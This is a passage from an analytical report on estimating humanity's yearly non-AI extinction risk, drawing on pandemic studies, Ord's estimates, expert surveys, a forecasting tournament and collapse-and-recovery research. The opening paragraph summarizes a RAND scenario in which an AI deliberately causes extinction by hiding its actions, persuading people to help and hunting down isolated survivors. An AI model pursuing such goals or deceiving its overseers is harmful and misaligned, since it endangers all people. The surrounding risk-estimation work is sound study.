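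The main obstacle was isolation, because communities would cut themselves off once they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to infect them or kill them some other way. Vermeer says none of the team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. The AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to hide its actions and persuade people to help, and the means to keep operating after society collapsed.

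RAND's scenario belongs in a model's AI risk, not in h, but much of the analysis also applies to human attackers. They would find the final stage harder than an AI would. A terrorist group that started a pandemic could lose its members, equipment and transport to it, leaving nobody to search for survivors. A state might keep a protected force, but its leaders would presumably want their own people to live.

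Sceptics can accept that engineered pandemics might kill billions and still give extinction a very low probability. Survivors would include people on remote islands, crews at sea and people in countries that closed their borders in time. Very few people want to kill everyone, and those who do have so far lacked the skill. Diagnostics, vaccines and surveillance also keep improving, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that breakthroughs could cut the risk by many orders of magnitude.

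### What happens when more people can try

The main reply to the sceptics is that the rarity of people who want to kill everyone protects humanity only while few people have dangerous capabilities. If one person in a million wanted to kill everyone, and 1,000 people had the means to attempt it, the chance that at least one of them wanted to would be about 0.1%. With a million capable people, it would be 63%. These invented numbers illustrate why falling costs, by giving more people the means, could matter more than any change in the number of fanatics.

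More attempts don't make each one more likely to succeed. If every attempt had a 1 in 10 million chance of killing everyone, 1,000 independent attempts would still have a combined chance of only about 1 in 10,000. After the first few attacks, governments would also restrict materials and people would isolate themselves sooner. However, several pathogens released around the same time might overwhelm defences that could cope with any one of them, as happened to some peoples of the Americas. If more people can launch attacks, the risk of very large pandemics clearly rises, but how much the risk of extinction rises depends on whether attacks can reach the same isolated survivors.

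Better defences don't fully solve this problem either. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that bringing every country's health system up to international standards would prevent 20% of deaths from ordinary biological attacks but only 1% of the existential risk, because someone trying to cause an existential catastrophe would probably design the attack to evade medical countermeasures. The 1% is another guess, though it seems right that the reduction would be smaller for existential risk. General defences such as protective equipment and physical isolation would be harder to evade than a particular vaccine.

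### Choosing an estimate

A modeller can fit a curve to past disasters, build a chain of scenarios or rely on expert judgment. Added to the low rate, the published estimates have these effects:

| Estimate of engineered-pandemic risk | Yearly rate | Expected future, no time preference | Effective horizon, ρ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory chain, low end | 1 in 62 million | 858,000 years | 999 years |
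| Laboratory chain, high end | 1 in 1.25 million | 513,000 years | 998 years |
| Power laws for terrorism and war combined | 1 in 530,000 | 328,000 years | 997 years |
| 2008 survey | 1 in 4,600 | 4,500 years | 820 years |
| Ord (includes other existential catastrophes) | 1 in 3,000 | 2,900 years | 750 years |

At a time preference of 2%, all five give a horizon of 49 or 50 years.

Curves work best within the range of the data. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, simulates rare, severe outbreaks of respiratory diseases and of viral fevers such as Ebola. This is useful for planning against familiar kinds of pandemics, but extinction lies far beyond the range of the data. The power law for terrorism has no upper limit, so nearly four-fifths of the attacks it places above 5 billion deaths would kill more people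 than are alive. The estimate is also sensitive to the slope, α. Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.41 makes an attack with 5 billion deaths about 7.5 times as likely. A curve also can't include a mechanism that has never operated, such as mirror life.

Scenario chains let readers see and challenge every assumption. But they leave out anything their builder didn't think of, such as state weapons programmes in the laboratory chain. The result can also depend almost entirely on one weakly supported number. If one research-related pandemic in 100 led to extinction, instead of one in 10,000, the laboratory chain's high estimate would rise to 1 in 12,500 per year.

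Experts can take new technology and unknown mechanisms into account, but nobody can check their probabilities against past extinctions. The 2008 survey also polled people at a conference on global catastrophe, who may worry about it more than most, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that the survey did not correct for response bias.

A scenario chain is the best of the three for a main estimate, as long as the modeller adds a separate allowance for routes it omits and reports an expert figure as a high case. This allowance will often make up most of this year's risk. A modeller who gives the survey a weight of 10% and the high end of the laboratory chain the other 90% gets a rate of about 1 in 44,000, nearly 30 times the chain's estimate. Averaging the horizons instead of the rates gives about 460,000 years, only a tenth less than the chain alone. Before using any of these figures, the modeller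 must also decide whether they include attacks that AI would help people carry out, because a growth-risk model may already count those as AI risk.

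## Turning expert estimates into a yearly rate that leaves AI out

Separate estimates for natural disasters, nuclear war and pandemics miss any danger that nobody has modelled. Experts who give one probability for all causes at least try to include such dangers, so modellers often use one of their totals. They most often use Toby Ord's estimate of one in six for the next hundred years, from *The Precipice* (2020). That estimate includes the risk from AI, which a modeller has to remove before using it as h.

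### Taking AI out of one in six

Ord estimates the chance that each cause will lead to an existential catastrophe within a century. The last column shows how much each cause adds to the yearly risk when AI is left out.

| Cause | Chance in 100 years | Share of the non-AI danger |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | – |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 37% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 37% |
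| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 22% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Supervolcanic eruptions | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in a million | Almost none |
| Exploding stars | 1 in a billion | Almost none |

One way to remove AI is to divide survival odds. On Ord's figures, humanity has a 5/6 chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe this century and a 9/10 chance of avoiding one from AI. If the dangers are independent, the risk from everything else is

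1 − (5/6)/(9/10) ≈ 7.4%,

or about 0.08% a year. The alternative is to multiply together the chances of surviving each non-AI cause. That gives a risk of 8.7%, or 0.09% a year, which is the middle rate.

The two yearly rates, 0.08% and 0.09%, differ because of rounding. With AI included, Ord's entries combine to 17.8%, slightly more than his overall estimate of one in six. He meant each entry only as an order of magnitude, so a modeller can use either rate.

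Subtracting 10 percentage points from 16.7% gives 6.7%, which is too low. Another catastrophe would have happened anyway in some of the futures that AI ruins, and a model of the world without AI has to count those.

AI accounts for 58% of the yearly risk in Ord's one-in-six total, so a model that uses that total as its non-AI baseline counts AI risk twice. For a planner with no time preference, this mistake cuts the expected future on the cautious path from 1,100 years to 550. In Jones's singularity case with a zero net discount rate, it raises the tolerable AI risk from 0.6% to 1.2%.

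### How solid the middle rate is

Nearly three-fifths of the middle rate comes from Toby Ord's "unforeseen" and "other" categories. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, the researcher Michael Aird says "other" covers dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. Aird was surprised that Ord rated this group about 20 times as dangerous as nuclear war, and unforeseen risks about 33 times as dangerous. Dropping both categories and keeping Ord's other non-AI estimates would give a rate of 0.037% a year.

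Giving unforeseen risks no weight would also be a mistake, because new technologies will probably bring more surprises like nuclear winter. But we cannot work out from the evidence about pathogens or warheads whether the allowance for them should be 1 in 30 or 1 in 3,000.

Ord's figures also cover permanent dystopias, which don't belong in h or in the effective background rate. The middle rate is therefore probably higher than the extinction rate Ord's views imply, although he doesn't say by how much.

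Even Ord's smaller estimates, such as 1 in 1,000 per century for existential catastrophe from nuclear war, rely heavily on judgment. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he said that with current arsenals there was no known scientific pathway from all-out nuclear war to human extinction, nor a solid account of how such a war could permanently end civilization. His estimate must therefore be largely an allowance for what scientists don't know. It works out at about 1 in 100,000 a year, close to the cautious estimate of 1 in 130,000 from the chain of war, cooling and famine.

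In the same talk, Ord went through what had changed since the book:

- **Climate change: risk down.** The world was no longer heading for the worst emissions scenario. Scientists had also narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which makes extreme outcomes less likely.
- **Nuclear war: risk up.** Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026, and a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the money for work on nuclear peace had pulled out.
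- **Pandemics: mixed.** Scientists had produced Covid vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten. But risky research on pathogens continued, and governments spent little on preparing for the next pandemic.
- **AI: mixed.** Governments were taking the danger seriously, while the largest technology companies had begun to race.

Ord gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed by that much. The changes he was sure about hardly affect the non-AI rate, h. Tripling the nuclear risk and removing the climate risk altogether would raise h from 0.091% to 0.092% a year. Tripling the risk from engineered pandemics would raise it to 0.16%.

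Ord wrote in the book that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If all the non-AI estimates were off by that much in the same direction, the rate would be either 0.03% or 0.28% a year. Aird thinks even this range may be too narrow, since the true risk from some causes could be orders of magnitude lower.

This range justifies the high rate better than its original source, Ord's one in six, which is the wrong number for non-AI risk. At 0.18% a year, the high rate is only twice the middle rate, so it falls within Ord's own margin of error. Ord also assumed that humanity would recognize these dangers and act. He thought the total risk would be about twice as high if it didn't, and if the non-AI part also doubled, it would come to about 0.18% a year. The high rate therefore makes sense as a pessimistic case, and a modeller who uses it should describe it that way.

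### Earlier surveys and estimates

Aird (2020) also collected dozens of published estimates in a public database. The informal survey at the 2008 Oxford conference, cited earlier for its pandemic figures, is the most useful for comparison. The median participant gave a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, including 5% from superintelligent AI. Dividing out AI leaves a 14.7% chance of extinction over 92 years, or 0.17% a year, which is almost exactly the high rate.

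The answers by cause imply a lower rate. Participants gave a 5% chance of extinction from weapons built with molecular nanotechnology, 2% from an engineered pandemic, 1% from nuclear war and 0.5% from a nanotechnology accident. With the small estimates for natural pandemics and nuclear terrorism, these combine to 8.4%, or 0.095% a year. Either the participants allowed for causes that the survey didn't list, or they didn't check that their answers were consistent.

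That 0.095% is close to the middle rate, but the people behind it were worried about different risks. Nearly two-thirds of it comes from nanotechnology, meaning machines that would build things atom by atom, which nobody has yet made. In Ord's table, nanotechnology is only one part of the "other" category, which has a total chance of 1 in 50.

Several individual estimates in the database don't separate AI from other causes, so they give only an upper limit on the risk their authors assigned to those other causes. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of extinction over five centuries at 30% or more in 1996, and 30% is about 0.07% a year. The philosopher Will MacAskill suggested around 2019 that existential risk this century was 1%, or about 0.013% a year. In 2003, the astronomer Martin Rees gave present civilization even odds of surviving the 21st century. That would be a risk of 0.7%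 a year, but it doesn't belong in a table of extinction rates because Rees was estimating the survival of civilization.

The disagreement is even wider for single causes. In response to Ord, the researcher James Fodor put the chance of extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002% over a century, about 1/17,000 of Ord's figure for existential catastrophe. Fodor warned readers not to take the number very seriously and offered it mainly to show how far he and Ord disagreed.

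### A tournament designed to make people argue

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were roughly half superforecasters and half specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. They answered 59 questions, first alone and then in teams. They wrote out their reasons and tried to change one another's minds, with prizes for persuasive arguments.

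Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored until then, so for the distant questions the organizers rewarded people for correctly predicting what other participants would say. This gives forecasters a reason to think hard about other people's arguments, though it may also reward them for guessing the consensus.

The announcement of the results, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, gives median chances of extinction by 2100 of 6% for the specialists and 1% for the superforecasters. The main causes looked like this:

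| Extinction by 2100 from | Median specialist | Median superforecaster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |

The two groups in the tournament disagreed much more about engineered pathogens than about AI, although most discussion of the tournament has been about AI. The specialists put the yearly risk from engineered pathogens at about 1 in 7,800, while the superforecasters put it at about 1 in 780,000, close to the 1 in 700,000 that Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated from past terrorism.

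The superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from nuclear war is about 1 in 105,000 a year, again near the figure from the cautious chain, while the specialists' is about 1 in 14,000. The specialists also gave an 8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, so they seem to have thought that such a catastrophe would have roughly a 1 in 15 chance of killing everyone. Research on nuclear winter offers little support for odds that high.

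Dividing out AI leaves an extinction risk by 2100 of 3.1% (0.040% a year) from the specialists' estimates and 0.62% (0.008% a year) from the superforecasters'. The specialist figure is rougher than it looks because it combines AI experts' 3% estimate for AI with a 6% total from specialists of every kind.

Adding up the separate causes gives a lower rate for both groups. Nuclear war and engineered pathogens together come to 0.020% a year for the specialists and about 0.001% for the superforecasters. Natural risks are too small to account for the difference. Medians of separate questions don't have to add up to the median for the total, and some respondents may have allowed for unknown causes. The choice of method changes h more than sevenfold for the superforecasters, so a modeller who relies on their estimates should report both values.

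Months of argument barely changed the groups' views. In the tournament's journal paper, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence even-handedly. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when the outcome will be known too late for them to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast.

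Participants have also offered more ordinary explanations. Some said that many teammates barely took part. One superforecaster thought the discussion was spread too thinly across the questions to reach the main points of disagreement. By that forecaster's account, many superforecasters saw AI progress as another round of hype and never looked closely enough to find out why others disagreed.

The groups also differed in their prior ties to the effective altruism movement, which has long treated extinction as a priority. About 42% of the specialists had attended one of its meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who think extinction is likely may be more inclined to study it, so some of the specialists' pessimism could have come before their expertise instead of resulting from it.

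### The estimates in one table

A more recent figure comes from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026 its mean estimate for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, with AI contributing about 3 points. Dividing out the AI risk leaves a 2.1% risk over 74 years, or 0.028% a year.

This figure is too high for h because it includes near-extinction. Another Metaculus question sets its threshold at a 95% fall in population, which would leave about 400 million people alive. Growiec and Prettner mention that the scoring creates an opposite bias, because forecasters can safely predict survival, knowing their points won't matter if everyone is dead. The 5% is also a mean, which can be well above the median. When Metaculus asked in 2019 whether no humans would be left alive in 2100, the median answer was 1% and the mean was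 8%.

| Source | Outcome | All causes | AI | Other causes | Yearly non-AI rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 19% | 5% | 14.7% | 0.17% (1 in 580) |
| Ord, entries combined | Existential catastrophe in 100 years | 17.8% | 10% | 8.7% | 0.091% (1 in 1,100) |
| Ord, total divided | Existential catastrophe in 100 years | 16.7% | 10% | 7.4% | 0.077% (1 in 1,300) |
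| Leslie, 1996 | Extinction in 500 years | 30% | Not separated | At most 30% | At most 0.071% |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 6% | 3% | 3.1% | 0.040% (1 in 2,500) |
| Metaculus, 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | 5% | 3% | 2.1% | 0.028% (1 in 3,600) |
| MacAskill, about 2019 | Existential catastrophe this century | 1% | Not separated | At most 1% | At most 0.013% |
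| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 1% | 0.38% | 0.62% | 0.008% (1 in 12,500) |

Among the sources that separate AI from other risks, the highest rate is about 22 times the lowest. Even the lowest is about 70 times the fossil record's upper bound on the natural extinction rate, so all these experts think that humans are now the main source of their own extinction risk.

The middle of the three rates in this report's calculations, 0.09%, is near the top of this table. The median of the five sources that separate AI from other risks, counting Ord once, is the specialists' 0.04%. For a planner with no time preference, lowering the rate from 0.09% to 0.04% lengthens the expected future from 1,100 years to 2,500. At a time preference of 2%, it lengthens the effective horizon only from 48 years to 49.

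Agreement between rows is weaker evidence than it appears. Aird warns that many estimators had probably seen one another's numbers or discussed them at length. The tournament gave participants a list of earlier forecasts of AI risk, and at least one participant suspected that people were reluctant to go above Ord's one in ten.

### When AI helps to cause a pandemic or a war

All these calculations remove the risks that experts classified as AI risks, but it is often unclear which risks those were. For example, a terrorist group could use a chatbot to design a pathogen, or a military AI could set off a nuclear war by mistaking an exercise for an attack. Experts might disagree about whether to classify these as AI catastrophes or as a pandemic and a nuclear war.

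Aird notes that "unaligned AI" in Ord's table might mean only systems that seize power for their own ends, or might also include systems that obey a malicious owner or destabilize nuclear strategy. In a 2024 talk, Ord treats help from language models as increasing the risk of bioterrorism, which suggests that at least some AI-assisted attacks belong in his pandemic entry. Dividing out his one-in-ten estimate for unaligned AI would then leave those attacks in h.

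A 2023 essay, *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, estimates that if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) by 2070, there is about a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe because people lose control of the AI. It puts another 6% on other AI-related catastrophes, including nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes worse. These figures rest on guesses at each branch of a scenario tree, so the even split is not precise. But if it is roughly right, a modeller's choice to count the second group as AI risk or leave it out could double the estimated AI risk or cut it in half.

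Combining h with an estimate of AI risk can omit some risks or count them twice, depending on what each covers. Growiec and Prettner's AI risk covers takeovers but not accidents or deliberate misuse, so combining it with an h that excludes everything to do with AI would omit AI-assisted pandemics. Combining a broad estimate of AI risk with Ord's pandemic entry would count many of those pandemics twice.

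The background rate is the danger that would remain if people decided against the AI. Any extra danger from going ahead with the AI counts as AI risk, even if the immediate cause of death is a virus. Starting from the decision that the model is used to evaluate works better than sorting risks by label, because the same pandemic can have a human culprit, a biological mechanism and an AI assistant.

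Suppose a government is deciding whether to allow the release of a powerful new system. These invented yearly extinction rates show how the rule works:

| Cause | No advanced AI | Today's AI only | New system released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | 0.010% | 0.015% | 0.025% |
| Other non-AI causes | 0.005% | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| Total | 0.015% | 0.020% | 0.030% |

Here h is 0.020%. It includes the pandemics that existing AI makes more likely, since refusing the new system wouldn't prevent them. The extra 0.010 percentage points count against the release and recur every year. For a planner with no time preference, they cut the expected future from 5,000 years to about 3,300, which is as bad as a one-in-three chance of extinction on the day of release. At a time preference of 2%, the same increase reduces the future's value by only about half a percent.

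A modeller who used 0.030% on both paths would miss this loss completely. If the question were whether to develop advanced AI at all, h would be 0.015%, and the harm from today's systems would count as AI risk too. The rule also counts AI's benefits. If the new system led to vaccines that cut the pandemic risk to 0.005%, the total would fall to 0.010%, and the modeller would credit the release with doubling the expected future.

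Surveys don't provide h in this form, because experts estimating the chance of a deadly pandemic by 2100 average over the futures they expect, most of which probably contain far more powerful AI. In the example, experts who thought release was 80% likely would give an average rate of 0.028%, although the right h is 0.020%. Dividing out the AI entry doesn't help, because it leaves the risk in a world that has advanced AI and survives it. Researchers surveying experts for growth-risk models would have to ask how likely extinction is *if nobody builds the system in question*.

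### How much to trust these forecasts

People are bad at expressing very small probabilities. The tournament's organizers also surveyed the public, and the median estimate of extinction risk dropped from 5% to 1 in 15 million when they asked for odds and gave different example answers. Experts are presumably more consistent, but they have trouble too. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

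The median of a set of expert estimates hides how widely they vary, and the mean can depend mostly on the few highest. If 99 experts say 1 in a million and one says 10%, the median is 1 in a million and the mean is about 1 in 1,000. A modeller can't tell from either number whether the expert who said 10% knows something the others don't or has made a mistake.

Forecasters get better at predicting elections or prices partly because they soon find out when they are wrong. They get no such feedback on extinction, and a few more years of survival would hardly help anyone choose between the rates in the table.

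Forecasters' accuracy on shorter-term questions gives no reason to prefer 0.040% to 0.008%, or the other way round. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall. Another write-up of the results, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about existential risk.

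Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given about a 2% chance, and specialists about 9%, that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. This is a reason to doubt their judgment about fast technological change, including their forecasts of AI risk, but a much weaker reason to doubt their estimates for nuclear winter or asteroids. The error is most relevant to h through biotechnology, where faster progress could help both attackers and defenders, so it isn't clear whether to adjust h up or down.

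The rest of the scorecard has a different weakness, which is that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. This is partly why simple rules, such as assuming that current trends will continue, did well. A forecaster who always expects trends to continue will score well on such questions until a disaster happens. Low estimates of extinction risk may be correct, but a few years without a disaster can't show that the people who made them understand the risk.

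Some critics conclude that such numbers shouldn't guide decisions at all, and *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues this about forecasts of extinction from AI. The objection is weak for natural hazards, since geologists and astronomers can count past events. It is much stronger for engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies, which account for most of the middle rate. A philosopher who reviewed Ord's book similarly argued that a reader who is sceptical enough about unprecedented events could put the total risk this century at one in 1,000, or about 1 in 100,000 a year, instead of Ord's one in six.

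Leaving h out of a growth-risk model sets it to zero, which is a more confident forecast than any in the table. Modellers can instead use the tournament's figures, which need less adjustment than Ord's because they are for extinction and come with separate estimates for AI. The gap between the tournament's two groups also represents expert uncertainty better than a single estimate would.

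## Adding collapses from which civilization does not recover

The tournament's figures cover only extinction, so a modeller who uses them also has to account for disasters that leave some survivors but permanently end industrial civilization. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between killing 99% of humanity and killing everyone is much greater than the difference between killing nobody and killing 99%. His claim is plausible only if the surviving 1% can rebuild, because a permanent collapse would destroy nearly as much value as extinction.

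Let c be the yearly chance of a collapse and r the chance that civilization eventually recovers from one. The effective background rate is then

h + c(1 − r).

If c is 0.1% and r is 90%, collapses add 0.01% a year, about 87 times the low rate. For a planner with no time preference, the expected future shrinks from 870,000 years to about 9,900. Other values of r give these results, with c still at 0.1% and h at the low rate:

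| Chance of recovery (r) | Added rate per year | Multiple of the low rate | Expected future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05% | 435 | 2,000 years |
| 90% | 0.01% | 87 | 9,900 years |
| 95% | 0.005% | 44 | 20,000 years |
| 99% | 0.001% | 9 | 90,000 years |
| 99.9% | 0.0001% | 0.9 | 465,000 years |

Raising r from 50% to 60% cuts the added rate by a fifth, while raising it from 90% to 99% cuts it by nine-tenths. Two people who both call recovery "very likely" can therefore have estimates of the added rate that differ by a factor of ten.

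c and r must also refer to the same kind of event. EA Forum's *Civilizational collapse* requires a drastic fall in population or social complexity across essentially the whole world for an extended period. Rodriguez requires only that nearly all the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, power and government, fail together for more than six months. Short failures are presumably more common and easier to recover from, so combining a c for short failures with an r for long ones would overstate the loss.

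### How often civilization might collapse

Estimates of c are even less settled than estimates of extinction risk. Ladish (2020), in *Update on civilizational collapse research*, argues that several scenarios each have more than a 1% chance of causing a collapse within the next century, which is at least 0.01% a year for each. The pseudonymous writer Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, tries yearly rates of 0.1%, 0.3% and 1.6%. With r at 90%, a c of 1.6% would add 0.16% a year, almost as much as the entire high rate.

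At the other extreme, Vasco Grilo put the chance that the climatic effects of nuclear war will kill half of humanity before 2050 at about 1 in 300,000, or roughly 1 in 8 million a year. Even that many deaths might not cause a collapse. Rodriguez thinks that if half of humanity died but roads, power lines and the climate were undamaged, some regions would probably keep their critical systems running. Some of the researchers Rodriguez cites are less confident, because modern supply chains are efficient but break easily.

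The cautious estimate for nuclear war gives a 0.075% yearly chance of a war with severe cooling. If every such war caused a collapse and r were 90%, nuclear war would add about 0.0075% (1 in 13,000) a year through permanent collapse, ten times as much as through extinction. Even if recovery were impossible, it would add only 0.075% a year, which is less than the middle rate of 0.09%.

### How few people could start again

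A population can recover from a very small number of people. Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population, the number needed to keep enough genetic diversity, at 100 to 1,000, assuming a reasonable balance of the sexes. *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021) gives a figure as low as 300. Falling below the minimum doesn't make extinction certain. About 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, although they have higher rates of several inherited diseases.

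Survivors would run into practical trouble long before they ran short of genes. Rodriguez considered how likely disasters of different sizes were to lead to extinction within about a generation:

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, severe cooling | "Very unlikely" |
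| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, perhaps with biological weapons | "Fairly unlikely" |
| 99.999% to 99.9999% | 80,000 to 8,000 | None | Passes 50% somewhere in this range |

Leftover supplies matter in all these cases. Rodriguez roughly calculates that they would keep billions of people alive for only a few months to a year, after which many would starve or die fighting over what was left. A much smaller population could live on the remainder for one to ten years while learning to farm, fish or hunt. Between 1 and 2 billion people already grow their own food as subsistence farmers.

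History also has discouraging examples. Well-equipped European explorers starved where local people lived comfortably, because they didn't know how to find or prepare the food around them. Rodriguez found almost all of the knowledge they lacked in a popular survival handbook. Survivors could therefore probably look up much of what they needed, but hungry people might not master it in time.

These estimates cover only the first generation or so. They leave out the risks of a second disaster and of centuries of stagnation, so a high chance of survival is necessary for a high r but not sufficient.

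### Whether survivors could rebuild industry

Toby Ord and Will MacAskill are both fairly optimistic about recovery. Ord argues in *The Precipice* that isolated peoples built civilizations at least seven times, and that survivors would have domesticated plants and animals, metal to reuse from the ruins, and proof that advanced technology is possible, all of which those peoples lacked. MacAskill puts the chance of recovery at about 95% if easily reached coal remains and about 90% if it doesn't.

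Past disasters give this view some support. The Black Death killed between 23% and 60% of Europeans, but Europe kept its towns, crafts and governments, and later became the first continent to industrialize. Hiroshima regained its prewar population within about fifteen years of the atomic bomb.

But the outside world survived in both cases. Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan, and the plague left buildings and tools intact. Rodriguez notes that many societies have collapsed and never recovered, but humanity carried on because other societies were unaffected. A global collapse would leave no unaffected region to send supplies or skilled people. Most people now also depend on industry for food, whereas most people in earlier collapses already lived by farming.

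There is better evidence that survivors could return to farming than that they could industrialize again. People in several regions took up farming independently after the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago, so survivors could probably do so again in a stable climate. Industry took off only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, and we can't tell from one case how much luck was involved. Song dynasty China had blast furnaces, water-powered textile machines and rapid growth in the eleventh century, but this progress stalled in the thirteenth. Some historians think China came close to an industrial revolution, while others think Britain had a rare combination of advantages.

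In a rough draft published in 2022, Rodriguez tried to estimate the recovery time anyway. The starting assumption was that conditions for industry would take about 10,000 years to appear if history ran again, or 90,000 if Britain was very lucky. Rodriguez then multiplied several guesses about how surviving people and materials would speed things up:

| Factor | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Depleted resources and leftover goods together | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
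| Knowledge in books and artefacts | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Together these make recovery about 3 to 90 times faster, so it takes 100 to 3,700 years in the better case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in the worse one. At the low rate, humanity would have a 97% to 99.99% chance of avoiding natural extinction for that long.

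Most of the gain comes from institutions, the factor Rodriguez was least sure about. Without that factor, the better case becomes 1,100 to 18,000 years, and recovery might be slower than the first rise of industry. The calculation also assumes that industry always returns if people last long enough, so it can't show how likely they are to never rebuild it. The 97% to 99.99% is therefore an optimistic range for r, and Rodriguez has since become more pessimistic. MacAskill's similar optimism isn't independent evidence, because MacAskill advised on the project. The draft also draws on conversations with Haydn Belfield, another researcher on collapse and recovery.

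Books are the best reason to expect a faster second attempt. The world has about 2.6 million libraries. Some 80,000 are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war, and paper can last for centuries in a dry climate. But people can lose a skill even when examples of it survive. Builders largely stopped making concrete after the fall of Rome, although the Pantheon's concrete dome was still standing. Small populations are especially likely to lose skills that people learn by practice, because fewer pupils surpass their teachers.

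### Fuel, climate and crops

Mining companies have already taken many of the easiest deposits of coal, oil and sulphur. Rodriguez replies that one open-pit mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850, and that survivors could reach such coal without advanced machinery. Charcoal could replace some of it. Lewis Dartnell, whose book on rebuilding civilization is the basis for much of Rodriguez's technical discussion, is less sure and has written that an industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult at best. MacAskill's two estimates of r are 95% and 90%, and using the lower one doubles the rate that collapses add, because the chance of not recovering rises from 5% to 10%.

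Fertilizer is another worry. Farmers can get nitrogen from manure and potassium from wood ash, but much of the phosphorus they use washes into rivers and the sea. Crushed bones could supply enough phosphorus for small farms, but industrial farming would need new mines.

Rodriguez became more pessimistic mainly because of climate change. Extreme warming might make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures could take hundreds of thousands of years to return to today's level. If survivors had to wait 300,000 years, they would have a 29% chance of dying out from natural causes first, even at the low rate. Ladish adds that radioactive contamination and persistent diseases could also limit how much technology survivors could support.

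Losing certain crops could be just as serious. David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after global disasters, points out that of the early farming civilizations, only the one in the Andes could have arisen without the grass family, which includes wheat, rice and maize. Seed vaults protect against the loss of individual varieties, but they wouldn't help if a disease still attacked the whole family when people replanted it.

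Denkenberger estimates the overall loss of humanity's long-term potential from such catastrophes at around 10%, including the possibility that a recovered society would have worse values and build them into AI. An r of 90% is a reasonable main value, with 99% as an optimistic case. A value of 50% or less needs to be justified by a specific barrier to rebuilding, such as a climate that stays hostile for hundreds of thousands of years.

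### What a delay costs

The formula so far treats a recovery as equally good whenever it comes. A planner with a time preference of ρ values a civilization that returns after D years at only e^(−ρD) of what it would be worth today. The effective background rate then becomes

h + c(1 − r·e^(−ρD)).

This assumes that life during the collapse adds nothing to welfare and ignores the chance of extinction while people rebuild. With a time preference of ρ = 1% and a recovery time of D = 300 years, e^(−ρD) is e^(−3), or 5%. For this planner, a collapse is 95% as bad as extinction even if recovery is certain.

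The effective horizons below are in years and use c = 0.1%, r = 90%, a 300-year recovery and the low rate for h:

| Pure time preference (ρ) | Value left after 300 years | Horizon without collapses | Counting permanent collapses only | Counting the delay too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 870,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 1,000 | 910 | 750 |
| 1% | 5% | 100 | 99 | 91 |
| 2% | 0.2% | 50 | 50 | 48 |

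A planner with no time preference cares whether people recover at all, but hardly cares about the 300-year delay, because natural causes have only about a 0.03% chance of ending humanity in that time. For a planner with a time preference of 1%, the horizon is about 91 years whether r is 50% or 99%. The evidence about recovery is therefore almost irrelevant to this planner, who needs a good estimate of c instead.

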